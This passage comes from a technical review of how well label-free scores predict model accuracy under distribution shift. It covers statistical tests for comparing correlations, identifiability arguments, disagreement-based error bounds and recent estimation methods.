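An interval over models describes how much ρ would vary if other models were evaluated on the same test set. Three other sources of error have to be handled separately.

A claim about natural shift in general depends on which shifts the researcher tested. ATC's correlations average 0.68 across the 29 test sets in ODP-Bench, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Treating the test sets as a random sample gives an interval of 0.57 to 0.79 for that average. ATC's average lead over agreement is 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.13, so the benchmark does not establish which is better. Many of the test sets share a model pool, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

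**Test images.** A small test set measures accuracy imprecisely. With the 180 photographs in CelebA's test set, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, this noise could lower a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.72. The actual drop is probably smaller, because all models are tested on the same photographs and an easy selection raises all their accuracies together.

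Retraining a model with a different random seed changes both its score and its accuracy. This matters when choosing an architecture to train, but not when choosing among finished models. Averaging over seeds shows which architecture is better, and the spread between seeds shows how far a single training run can be from that average.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how much the choice of resampling matters. They studied automatic scores for text summaries. Researchers judge these scores by their correlation with human ratings across summarisation systems. The data form a grid of systems and input texts, much like models and test images. They randomly split both the systems and the texts into halves, computed a 95% interval for Pearson's $r$ on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation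 in the other half.

| Method | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap over systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap over inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap over both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

The paper compares these rates with 95%, which is too strict because the correlation in the second half is also an estimate. A correct interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Even compared with 83%, resampling only the inputs gives intervals that are too narrow on all three datasets. Intervals from resampling test images while keeping the models fixed would also be too narrow to support a claim about new models.

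### Comparing two predictors on the same models

Suppose one predictor has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across 30 models and another has 0.70. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.62 to 0.90 and 0.45 to 0.85, overlap widely, but the overlap alone doesn't determine whether the difference is real. Both predictors are evaluated on the same models, so an unusual pool may raise or lower both correlations together.

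Williams's test takes this into account. With $r_{1a}$ and $r_{2a}$ for the two correlations with accuracy and $r_{12}$ for the correlation between the predictors, it computes

$$t=(r_{1a}-r_{2a})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{1a}+r_{2a})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

where $K=1-r_{1a}^2-r_{2a}^2-r_{12}^2+2r_{1a}r_{2a}r_{12}$, and compares the result with a $t$ distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. If the two predictors correlate at 0.95 with each other, $t$ is 2.9 and the p-value is below 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the predictors were equally good. If they correlate at 0.5, $t$ is 0.98 and the p-value is 0.34. Papers seldom need extra experiments to report $r_{12}$, and without it readers cannot run the test.

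Steiger's test makes the same comparison on Fisher's scale. Both tests assume normal data, so they are approximate for rank correlations. A paired bootstrap avoids this assumption. It computes both correlations on each resample and records the difference, and it can also resample whole configurations. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test that randomly swaps the two predictors' standardised scores. In their simulations, it detected real differences more often than Williams's test or the paired bootstrap.

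Mahbub and Biswas use Steiger's test to compare STAMP with performance on the original X-rays, find no significant difference, and call the two statistically equivalent. But a non-significant result does not show equivalence, because a test on 44 models could easily miss a moderate difference. The p-values are also doubtful. The main text reports that they are at least 0.541, but the appendix lists values between 0.489 and 0.523. For MIMIC-CXR, where the correlations are 0.760 and 0.832, a test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of 0.37, and Steiger's test, which accounts for the pairing, should give a lower one.

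A paired comparison also requires evaluating both scores on the same models. STAMP has an average ρ of 0.715 across 44 models, while its closest competitor, a variant that uses rotated images, has an average of 0.709 across 31. These averages cannot show which of the two is better.

### Picking the best of many scores

If a study tests many scores and highlights the one with the highest correlation, that correlation is probably too high, because chance is likely to have raised it. Suppose ten scores all have a true correlation of 0.7 and the errors in their estimated correlations are independent. With 30 models, the highest estimate will typically be about 0.82. In practice, many scores use the same confidences and have similar errors. If those errors correlate at 0.75, the expected highest estimate falls to about 0.77.

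The same problem arises when researchers try several versions of their own score, or several settings, and report the one that worked best. They can avoid it by choosing the score on one group of models and test sets and reporting its correlation on another. If there are too few models to split, they can use a bootstrap, repeating the selection in every resample and evaluating the chosen score on the models left out.

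### The checks on STAMP

Mahbub and Biswas report more checks than most of the studies discussed so far. The results below are for 27 ImageNet models.

| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test: shuffle the scores and recompute ρ | p-value of 0.0001 or less on all five test sets | A chance result from independent models with no real association |
| Bootstrap over models | 0.935 to 0.996 on ObjectNet, 0.745 to 0.976 on ImageNet-C | A weak correlation among similar models, if the models are independent |
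| Leave one model out | ρ changes by at most 0.026 | A correlation produced by one outlier |
| One model per architecture | ρ of 0.986 across ten models | A correlation that comes only from larger and smaller versions of the same architecture |

The permutation test checks only whether there is any association at all. A score that only reflects in-distribution accuracy would pass it easily. For the X-ray models, the paper reports permutation p-values below $10^{-10}$, but 10,000 shuffles cannot establish a value much below 0.0001, so those p-values must come from a formula.

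The bootstrap intervals are wider than the Fisher intervals that the paper also reports. On Dollar Street, for example, the bootstrap gives 0.799 to 0.991 and Fisher's method gives 0.870 to 0.972. The models probably do not follow the normal distribution that Fisher's method assumes.

Leaving out one model barely changes a correlation driven by a group of similar models, because the rest of the group remains. Removing several can change it more. On VinDr-CXR, STAMP's ρ rises from 0.855 across all 44 models to 0.89 across the 40 with complete stored results.

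Using one model per architecture is the most informative check here because it removes much of the dependence between models. Fisher's interval for ten models runs from 0.94 to almost 1, so the correlation remains strong even with so few. The ρ of 0.986 may be an average over several selections, since ten models without ties can give 0.976 or 0.988 but nothing in between.

The paper also calculates that a study with 27 models has a 97% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.7 from zero. This does not mean that 27 models are enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.85, or one good score from another.

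### What 13 language models can settle

A recent example shows how little we can conclude from a small pool of models. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) ranks language models for a particular task without labelled data by having the models write questions, answer them and grade each other's answers. The study concerns task ranking, not distribution shift, but its evidence has the same form.

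CoEval's ranking of 13 models, based on a plain average of the grades, correlated with their known accuracy on science questions at a ρ of 0.88. Giving more weight to questions that separate the models, and to graders that agree with the others, raised ρ to 0.95 and Kendall's τ from 0.76 to 0.87.

With 13 models, Fisher's intervals are 0.64 to 0.96 for the plain average and 0.84 to 0.99 for the weighted version. The improvement in τ amounts to ordering about four more of the 78 pairs of models correctly. Whether the difference is significant in a paired test depends on how closely the two rankings agree, which the paper does not report. Williams's test would give a p-value of 0.14 if the rankings correlated at 0.90 and 0.04 if they correlated at 0.95.

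The weighted version was also the best of four compared on these 13 models, so its 0.95 is probably somewhat optimistic. The results are good evidence that CoEval can separate strong models from weak ones, since the pool ranges from GPT-4o to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but they are weak evidence that the weighting helps.

### Studies that vary the evaluation itself

Researchers in two related fields have tested directly how much their conclusions depend on the choice of models and data. The first is the study of transferability metrics, which predict how well a pretrained model will do after further training on a new, labelled dataset. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) ran 715,000 comparisons of five such metrics. Each comparison combined a pool of models, a target dataset and a measure of success, such as Pearson's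 $r$ or Kendall's τ. They changed one of these three at a time and computed τ between the old and new rankings of the metrics.

| What changes | Choosing a pretraining dataset | Choosing an architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Model pool | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Changing the target dataset had the largest effect. A metric called NLEEP was best in 73% of comparisons for choosing an architecture, but in only 4% for choosing a pretraining dataset.

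The values for model pools probably overstate how stable the ranking of metrics is. Each pool contained 11 of 16 models or 14 of 19, so any two pools had many models in common. Entirely new models could change the ranking more. The overlap also means that the 715,000 comparisons are far from independent.

They also examined a design that keeps the model fixed and varies the target dataset. When the datasets had different numbers of classes, the best metric had an average weighted τ of 0.898, but counting the classes gave 0.866. When every dataset had the same number of classes, the best metric reached only 0.543. The number of classes played much the same role here as severity can in tests on corrupted images.

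In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) varied only the sample of target images. From a set of breast ultrasound images, they drew five random subsets, each with 5% of the images (about 27) and the same mix of classes. The metric LogME ranked a model pretrained on blood cells first among 12 candidates on four subsets and last on the fifth.

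The ranking that the metrics were supposed to predict was also unstable, so no metric could reliably match it. When researchers repeated the further training on different samples of the ultrasound images, the same model came third, sixth or tenth. On another dataset, every candidate reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so their order depended on tiny differences.

The other field is machine translation, where automatic metrics score translation systems and researchers check the scores against human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recomputed Pearson's $r$ after removing systems with unusually good or bad human ratings.

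| Language pair | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (22 systems, 2 outliers) | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German (22 systems, 2 outliers) | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh (11 systems, 2 outliers) | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English (11 systems, 1 outlier) | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For English–German, YiSi-2 gave the worst system a low score but did not distinguish between the others, as in the five-model example with one very weak model. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation, as it did for Gujarati–English, where most metrics had scored the outlier too highly.

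Correlations across very small groups of systems were erratic. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 across the top four, although the two groups share three systems.

Mathur and colleagues identify outliers by the human ratings alone. They divide each system's distance from the median rating by a robust estimate of the spread, and remove the system if the result exceeds 2.5. A study of performance predictors could apply the same rule to true accuracy and report ρ with and without the outliers. Removing models because they lie far from the fitted line relating score to accuracy would be a mistake, since those may be the models the predictor gets wrong.

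## What theory says about carrying a correlation over to new data

A correlation across past test sets helps a user only if it also holds on the next, unlabelled one. No amount of unlabelled data can guarantee this on its own.

### The relabelling argument

Suppose two models make the same prediction on 80% of a hospital's unlabelled images and different predictions on the other 20%. Both models are right on 70% of all the images and both are wrong on 10%. The 20% on which they differ could have either of two sets of true labels.

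| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Model that is right on every disputed image | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Accuracy of model 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of model 2 | 70% | 90% |

The images and both models' outputs are the same in the two worlds, so any score computed from them is also the same. A score that ranks the models correctly in world A therefore ranks them wrongly in world B. The worlds differ only in the labels of the new images, so more unlabelled images or more labelled images from the original hospital would not help.

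Unlabelled data can still limit how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong model. Two models' accuracies can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, which is 20 points here. If the models agreed on 99% of the images, the hospital would lose at most one point of accuracy by picking the worse one.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) proves a similar result for a diagnostic system that answers only half of its cases. The system can choose the cases with the highest top score or those with the largest gap between the top two scores. The proof constructs two sets of true labels that both fit the same scores and an overall accuracy of 50%. With one set, choosing by the gap gives 100% accuracy on the answered cases and choosing by the top score gives 50%. With the other, the results are reversed.

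### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

Garg and colleagues give the corresponding result for estimating accuracy. Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the distribution of inputs and labels in the original data, $p_t(x)$ the distribution of the new inputs, and $p_t(y\mid x)$ the probability of each label for a given new input. They assume we know $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ exactly, as if we had unlimited samples, and they allow any classifier. Then the accuracy on the new data is identifiable, meaning that only one value fits what we know, if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one $p_t(y\mid x)$.

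The proof uses two classes. If only one $p_t(y\mid x)$ is possible, the accuracy can be computed from it. If two are possible, consider a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts the class that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its error is higher under the first, but everything known is the same in both cases, so the accuracy cannot be determined.

The result covers all classifiers together, so the accuracy of some individual networks may still be predictable. For example, two different sets of labels give a network the same accuracy if they make the same number of its predictions correct. But a method that works has to rely on some property of the shift or the networks.

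It follows that no method is right under every kind of shift. For example, suppose a model predicts a tumour whenever an image shows a dark spot. In the original data, half the patients have tumours, and spots appear in 90% of tumour images and 40% of the others, so the model's accuracy is 75%. At a new clinic, the share of images with spots is 80% instead of 65%. There are two simple explanations:

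- Under covariate shift, a spot means the same as before. Of the patients with a spot, 69% have a tumour, and of those without one, 86% do not. Accuracy is $0.8\times0.69+0.2\times0.86$, or about 73%.
- Under label shift, tumours have become more common but look the same as before. The share of spots then implies that 80% of patients have tumours, and accuracy is $0.9\times0.8+0.6\times0.2$, or 84%.

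A method that is correct in one case is off by about 11 points in the other, and the unlabelled images fit both.

### What extra assumptions add

If labels depend on inputs as before, the original labelled data can be reweighted to resemble the new data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In the clinic example, each old image with a spot gets a weight of 1.23, and each one without a spot gets 0.57. This weighting identifies every model's accuracy, and therefore the ranking. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the assumption as common in performance estimation, and studies cases in which the population changes while faults also appear in the data.

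Reweighting also requires the new inputs to occur in the original data. A drawing of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one, but a collection of photographs contains no drawings to reweight. The relabelling argument still applies to inputs that are missing from the original data.

A bound on the size of the shift gives a weaker guarantee. If no combination of input and label is more than $B$ times as common in the new data as in the old, a model's error on the new data is at most $B$ times its error on the old data. With $B=3$, a model with an old error of 2% has a new error of at most 6%, and a model with an old error of 20% has a new error of at most 60%. These limits do not determine how the models rank on the new data, because the model with the lower limit can still have the higher error.

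If class frequencies stay the same in the new data, they set a minimum error rate. For example, if a model labels 70% of images "tumour" and only 50% show one, at least 20% of its labels are wrong. For a model whose predictions are nearly certain, the confidence optimal transport (COT) estimate equals this minimum. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class frequencies of the training data in a similar way. Most of its error-rate estimates were off by less than 0.1, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes.

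But stable frequencies are not enough to choose between two models. If each model predicts "tumour" on a different half of the disputed images, worlds A and B contain the same number of tumours.

We can instead assume that each class looks the same as before but that its frequency may change. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) explains that the new inputs are then a mixture of the original class distributions, whose proportions a statistician can estimate. In the clinic example, this means solving $0.9\pi+0.4(1-\pi)=0.8$ for the share of tumours $\pi$. Deng and colleagues suggest adding such an estimate to their scores in future work, because the scores that reward evenly spread predictions fail when class frequencies are very unequal.

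If the models were calibrated on the new data, each model's average confidence would equal its accuracy, so average confidence would rank the models correctly. In the relabelling example, if model 1 has an average confidence of 0.9, it can be calibrated in world A but not in world B, so assuming that it is calibrated amounts to assuming that world A is the real one.

Disagreement between networks has the same limitation. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* proves that average disagreement differs from average error by no more than the ensemble's calibration error, taken over all classes together. Kirsch and Gal show that average disagreement equals the average error the networks would have if the ensemble's probabilities were correct. Suppose 20% of the networks choose class A for an input and 80% choose class B. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree 32% of the time, whichever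 label is right. If A is the right label for 70% of such inputs and B for the rest, a random network is wrong 62% of the time.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) needs the number of wrong predictions above its threshold to equal the number of right ones below it, but it does not need full calibration. Garg and colleagues prove that this equality holds in a simplified setting with a linear classifier, one reliable feature and one spurious feature, where the shift changes only how often the spurious feature is misleading. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy. Real subpopulation shifts evidently break the proof's conditions, since ATC ranked models poorly on some of them in ODP-Bench.

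### The theorem behind meta-distribution energy

Peng and colleagues support meta-distribution energy (MDE) with a theorem about the negative log-likelihood loss $L$. With $f_j(x_i)$ for the logit of class $j$ and $y_i$ for the true class, it states that for each input

$$\mathrm{MDE}_i-L_i=\frac{f_{y_i}(x_i)-\max_j f_j(x_i)}{T}$$

The right-hand side is zero if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. It contains the true label, so nobody can use it to infer the loss from MDE without labels. Relabelling the data changes the loss but not MDE. The proof also takes the constant $T$ to 0, but in practice $T$ is usually 1.

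A more basic problem is that MDE compares energies across a whole test set, so for a single input it is always 0. The left-hand side is then just $-L_i$, and the theorem only shows that, as $T$ approaches 0, the loss disappears for right predictions but not for wrong ones. The case for MDE therefore rests on its measured correlations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the method assumes synthetic transformations can approximate the unknown test conditions.

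### Bounds based on disagreement

Some methods aim for an upper limit on the error instead of a close estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the model $h$ on the original data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. The critic $h'$ is a linear classifier that uses the model's features or logits. Its disagreement discrepancy is

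$$\Delta(h,h')=\text{disagreement}_{\text{new}}(h,h')-\text{disagreement}_{\text{old}}(h,h')$$

If the critic's predictions were the true labels, $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in the model's error. The method assumes that the true labels give a discrepancy no larger than the critic's. With $n_S$ old and $n_T$ new examples, it then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\le\text{error}_{\text{old}}+\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

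where the old error and $\Delta$ are the values measured on these examples. Suppose the old error is 8%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of the old data and 25% of the new data. With 5,000 examples of each kind and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 8 + 23 + 4.8, or about 36%.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the theorem does not derive the bound from anything weaker. But the assumption is concrete enough to predict a failure. Domain-adversarial training makes a network's features look alike on old and new data, which makes it hard for any critic to agree with the network on the old data and disagree with it on the new. As this predicts, the bound fails more often for such networks.

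Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, noticed that the critic's training objectives conflict where old and new inputs overlap. Their version does not reward disagreement there, and it assumes that within the overlap the model does no worse on new data than on old data. They compared both bounds, computed from logits, with two ordinary estimates. In the table, a prediction is safe if the true error does not exceed it.

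| Method | Standard training: MAE in points | Standard training: safe | Adversarial training: MAE in points | Adversarial training: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| COT | 7.0 | 25% | 8.1 | 18% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| Mishra and Liu | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

With standard training, the newer bound is closer to the true error but fails on about 7% of shifts, although $\delta$ was set to 1%. Neither bound guarantees that models are ranked correctly, since a model with a limit of 30% can have a higher error than one with a limit of 36%.

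The general form of the bound has another term, $\lambda$, the lowest total error that a single classifier can reach on the old and new data together. Computing $\lambda$ requires labels for the new data. Mishra and Liu set it to zero by assuming that the same labelling rule applies to both datasets.

The same quantity, $\lambda$, appears in work that adapts testable learning to distribution shift, beginning with *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). In this work, an algorithm trains a classifier and compares the old and new inputs, then either guarantees a low error or rejects the task. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends this to networks that predict numbers. It makes no assumptions about the new inputs, but its guarantee includes $\lambda$. If the labelling rule has changed, $\lambda$ can be so large that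 the guarantee is useless, even though it still holds.

### What unlabelled data can check

| Assumption | What unlabelled data can show |
|---|---|
| Labels depend on inputs as before | Whether similar inputs occur in the original data, but not whether their labels have changed |
| No combination of input and label is more than $B$ times as common | A violation, if some inputs are more than $B$ times as common |
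| Each class looks as before | A violation, if no mixture of the original classes fits the new inputs |
| Class frequencies are stable | Nothing, unless each class also looks as before |
| Several models are calibrated | A violation, if confident models disagree too often |
| The critic's discrepancy is large enough | A rough hint from how easily the critic trains |

The check on calibration follows from the relabelling example. Two models that disagree on 20% of inputs have accuracies that add up to at most 180%, so they cannot both be calibrated if each has an average confidence of 95%.

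These checks can reveal that an assumption is false, but passing them does not prove it true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that more unlabelled inputs give a more precise picture of the inputs but do not reveal which labelling rule produced the data. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) considers methods that return a set of possible classes and guarantee a chosen probability of including the true one. To keep that guarantee without new labels or further assumptions, the sets have to include almost every class in the worst case.

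Confirming such an assumption requires labels, which Rosenfeld and Garg used to test their own on shifts with at least 500 test examples. They could confirm it with near certainty for 56% of these shifts when the critic used features, and for 26% when it used logits. The test was inconclusive for the rest.

### A ceiling for scores that ignore the new data

A score that uses no data from the new source, such as in-distribution accuracy or STAMP, gives one ranking for all shifts. How well it can do depends on how similar the true rankings are. Centre each list of ranks and scale it to length 1, so that Spearman's $\rho$ between two lists is their dot product. If $u$ is the score's ranking, $a$ and $b$ are the true rankings on two test sets, and $r$ is the correlation between $a$ and $b$, then

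$$u\cdot a+u\cdot b=u\cdot(a+b)\le\lVert a+b\rVert=\sqrt{2+2r}$$

If the score correlates equally with both true rankings, that correlation is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$.

*Beyond Random Splits* (Chung, Li and colleagues, 2026), a drug-discovery study, shows how low this ceiling can be. The researchers trained 12 architectures to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, using 718,800 drug–protein pairs. They then ranked the architectures by prediction error under each of four shifts: drugs with new scaffolds (core structures), drugs from new clusters of similar molecules, new proteins, and pairs in which both the drug and the protein were new.

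| Two shifts | $\rho$ between the true rankings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffolds; new drug clusters | 0.895 | 0.97 |
| New scaffolds; new proteins | 0.448 | 0.85 |
| New proteins; both new | −0.476 | 0.51 |
| New scaffolds; both new | −0.727 | 0.37 |
| New drug clusters; both new | −0.769 | 0.34 |

The architecture that did best on new scaffolds did worst when both the drug and the protein were new. A score with a $\rho$ of 0.9 on new scaffolds could have a $\rho$ of at most about −0.36 when both were new.

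The ceiling applies here to scores that are fixed for each architecture, such as its number of parameters. Chung and colleagues retrained every architecture for each shift, so a score computed from the trained weights could change between shifts even if it used no data from the new source. The rankings in the table come from validation sets. On separate test sets, the correlation between the "new scaffolds" and "both new" rankings is −0.62, which raises the ceiling to 0.43.

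The same geometry limits what a high correlation on several test sets can prove about a score. STAMP's correlations of 0.984 on ObjectNet and 0.905 on ImageNet-C are possible only because the true rankings on those two sets correlate at 0.81 or more.

### What would make a new shift similar

Rosenfeld and Garg argue that anyone who relies on a predictor because it worked in past experiments assumes that whatever made it work will also hold for future shifts. They connect this assumption to Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. A correlation over past test sets is inductive evidence, and it applies to new shifts only to the extent that they resemble the shifts in those test sets.

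Similar inputs don't guarantee that a correlation will carry over, since worlds A and B have identical inputs. Nor does sharing a named type of shift. In the data of Chung and colleagues, the validation and test rankings of architectures correlate at 0.95 for new scaffolds and 0.92 when both drug and protein are new, but at 0.24 for new proteins. The best architecture can differ between two samples of new proteins. The architectures also had fairly similar errors on new proteins, which makes their order less stable.

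Garg and colleagues found a comparable problem with images. They fitted a line to predict accuracy from difference of confidences (DoC) using shifted images of familiar subgroups, then applied it to new subgroups of the same classes. The line reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but average thresholded confidence (ATC) had an error of only 10.2 points without a fitted line.

The relationship between the score and the model's mistakes has to stay the same on the new data. For ATC, the number of wrong predictions above the threshold must still match the number of correct predictions below it. For COT, the class frequencies must still be close to the original ones. When the goal is to choose a model, the score must also relate to mistakes in the same way for every candidate. Because this relationship involves the labels, a user has to use knowledge of how the data arose, including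 the scanner, the patients and the rules for diagnosis, to argue that it holds.

Test sets are similar in one precise sense, called exchangeability, if every order in which they could have appeared was equally likely. If a new hospital is exchangeable with $n$ earlier ones, the probability that a predictor's error there exceeds all its earlier errors is at most $1/(n+1)$, or about 5% after 20 hospitals. This bound can't be assumed for a hospital when the earlier test sets are drawings, corrupted photographs and satellite images.

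Rosenfeld and Garg tested whether a correction chosen on some benchmark datasets works on another. They lowered each method's accuracy estimates by a fixed amount, chosen to make 95% of them safe (no higher than the true accuracy) on all datasets but one, then applied the same correction to the remaining dataset. For ATC, 94.4% of the corrected estimates were safe, but the others were too high by an average of 8.8 points. When the target was 99%, only 95.6% of COT's estimates were safe.

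Labelling a few inputs from the new source can replace much of this guesswork. Only the inputs on which two models disagree matter for choosing between them. If they disagree on 20% of inputs, labelling a random 100 of those gives the difference in accuracy with a standard error of at most 2 percentage points. With 100 labels spread over all inputs, the standard error can be as high as 4.5 points.

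## Tests of estimation error and model choice

Researchers with labelled test sets can measure how many percentage points an estimate is off, and how much accuracy a user loses by choosing the model with the highest score instead of the most accurate one. Either can be large even when the correlation is high.

### Systematic error

Suppose a predictor overestimates a classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points at each of five hospitals.

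| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 82% | 78% | 71% | 66% | 60% |
| Estimate | 96% | 92% | 85% | 80% | 74% |

Adding 0.14 to every value changes neither the ranks nor the distances from the average, so $r$, $\rho$ and $\tau$ are all 1. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimate and truth, is 14 points. If the classifier must be withdrawn wherever its accuracy is below 75%, the estimates would lead to withdrawal only at hospital 5, although its true accuracy is also below 75% at hospitals 3 and 4.

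In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) gave nine small language models 1,440 multiple-choice questions and estimated each model's accuracy without labels, from how the models' answers agreed. One estimator, OW-L, fits the accuracies to a table of how often each pair of models gives each combination of answers. Another, OW-I, first infers a probable answer to each question and then counts how often each model gives that answer. Both ranked the models almost correctly. The $\rho$ between estimated and true accuracy was 0.97, which in a ranking of nine amounts to about two swaps between neighbours. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, OW-L by 0.14 on average and OW-I by 0.10.

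The study does not involve distribution shift, and ranking these models was fairly easy because their accuracies on the full benchmark ranged from 24% to 75%. The overestimation probably comes from shared mistakes. OW-L assumes that wrong answers are equally likely, but when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer over 10 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. An estimator that ignores this treats some shared mistakes as evidence that both models are right.

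How much the bias matters depends on how the estimates are used. Rozza and colleagues used them to weight the models' votes. The weighted votes were correct 71.3% of the time with OW-L and 71.6% with OW-I, compared with 62.3% for a simple majority vote. But the same estimates would mislead someone deciding whether a single model is accurate enough to use.

The mean squared error shows which part of the error a correlation reflects. If the estimates $\hat a$ have standard deviation $\sigma_{\hat a}$ and the accuracies $a$ have standard deviation $\sigma_a$,

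$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\hat a_i-a_i)^2=\left(\bar{\hat a}-\bar a\right)^2+\left(\sigma_{\hat a}-r\sigma_a\right)^2+(1-r^2)\,\sigma_a^2$$

The first term is the squared bias. The second is large if the estimates vary too much or too little. The third is the scatter left after fitting the best straight line. A high $r$ keeps only the third term small. In the hospital example, the second and third terms are zero, so the whole error is bias.

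### Converting scores to accuracies

Researchers usually turn a surrogate score into an accuracy estimate by fitting a line to labelled test sets, often corrupted copies of one set. This can fail. Suppose a researcher fits the line to three blurred sets and gets an estimate equal to the score minus 0.05.

| Test set | Score | True accuracy | Line's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 0.90 | 85% | 85% |
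| Medium blur | 0.70 | 65% | 65% |
| Heavy blur | 0.50 | 45% | 45% |
| Paintings | 0.80 | 63% | 75% |
| Cartoons | 0.70 | 53% | 65% |
| Sketches | 0.60 | 43% | 55% |

The correlation $r$ is 1 among the blurred sets, 1 among the artistic ones, and 0.91 over all six. But every estimate for an artistic set is 12 points too high. This could happen if the model becomes less confident as blur causes more mistakes, but stays confident about drawings it gets wrong. No statistic computed on the blurred sets would reveal the problem. Refitting the line to all six sets would halve the error on the artistic ones but make the estimates for the blurred sets 6 points too low.

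Another kind of conversion uses a threshold and needs only labelled in-distribution data, as in average thresholded confidence (ATC). *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* does this with a score that draws on a second, general-purpose model such as CLIP. The method, called FRAP, has four steps:

1. Adjust the second model's confidence until its probabilities resemble those of the tested model as closely as possible. This needs no labels.
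2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model.
3. Multiply the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products. The sum is high if both models favour the same class with confidence.
4. Choose a threshold for these sums on labelled validation images, as ATC does for confidence. The share of new images below it is the estimated error.

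Like a fitted line, the threshold can be wrong for a new shift.

### Recent results for estimation error

With CLIP as the second model, FRAP had an average MAE of 6.53 percentage points over 18 groups of test sets. The next best method, COTT (confidence optimal transport with a threshold), had 6.72. These averages do not establish which method is better, because the difference between the two methods' errors varied widely across groups, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. On a natural shift of CIFAR-10, FRAP's error was 2.1 points and COTT's was 12.0, but on corrupted images in 200 ImageNet classes, FRAP's error was 10.0 and COTT's was 4.4. Each method had the lowest error on six of the 18 groups.

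FRAP's lead also depends on the four groups derived from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the other 14 groups, COTT's average error is 5.2 points and FRAP's is 6.9. One of the four groups is CIFAR-100's ordinary test set, which is not shifted. ATC should be nearly exact there, because its threshold is set to match the accuracy on validation data of the same kind, but its error is 12.7 points. This could happen if the validation set included images the networks were trained on.

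Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, estimate accuracy directly from the logits. Their method places reference points called anchors among the logits of labelled validation data. Each anchor $j$ has a position $c_j$, a peak $h_j$ and a constant $v_j$ that sets how quickly its influence fades. For an input with logits $z$, the estimated probability of a correct prediction is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-I}},\qquad I=\sum_j h_j\,e^{-v_j^2\,d(z,c_j)^2}$$

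where $d$ is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two lists of logits. Anchors with positive peaks mark regions where the model tends to be right, and those with negative peaks mark regions where it tends to be wrong. Training adjusts the anchors to fit the validation data. If no anchor has much influence on an input, the method falls back on the accuracy of a random guess. The estimated accuracy is the average probability over the test set.

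The ALSA paper argues that logits are better than softmax probabilities because the softmax discards differences in size. But ALSA uses cosine distance, which also ignores size, so doubling all the logits leaves its estimate unchanged. If the method works better, there must be another reason, such as that it treats different classes differently.

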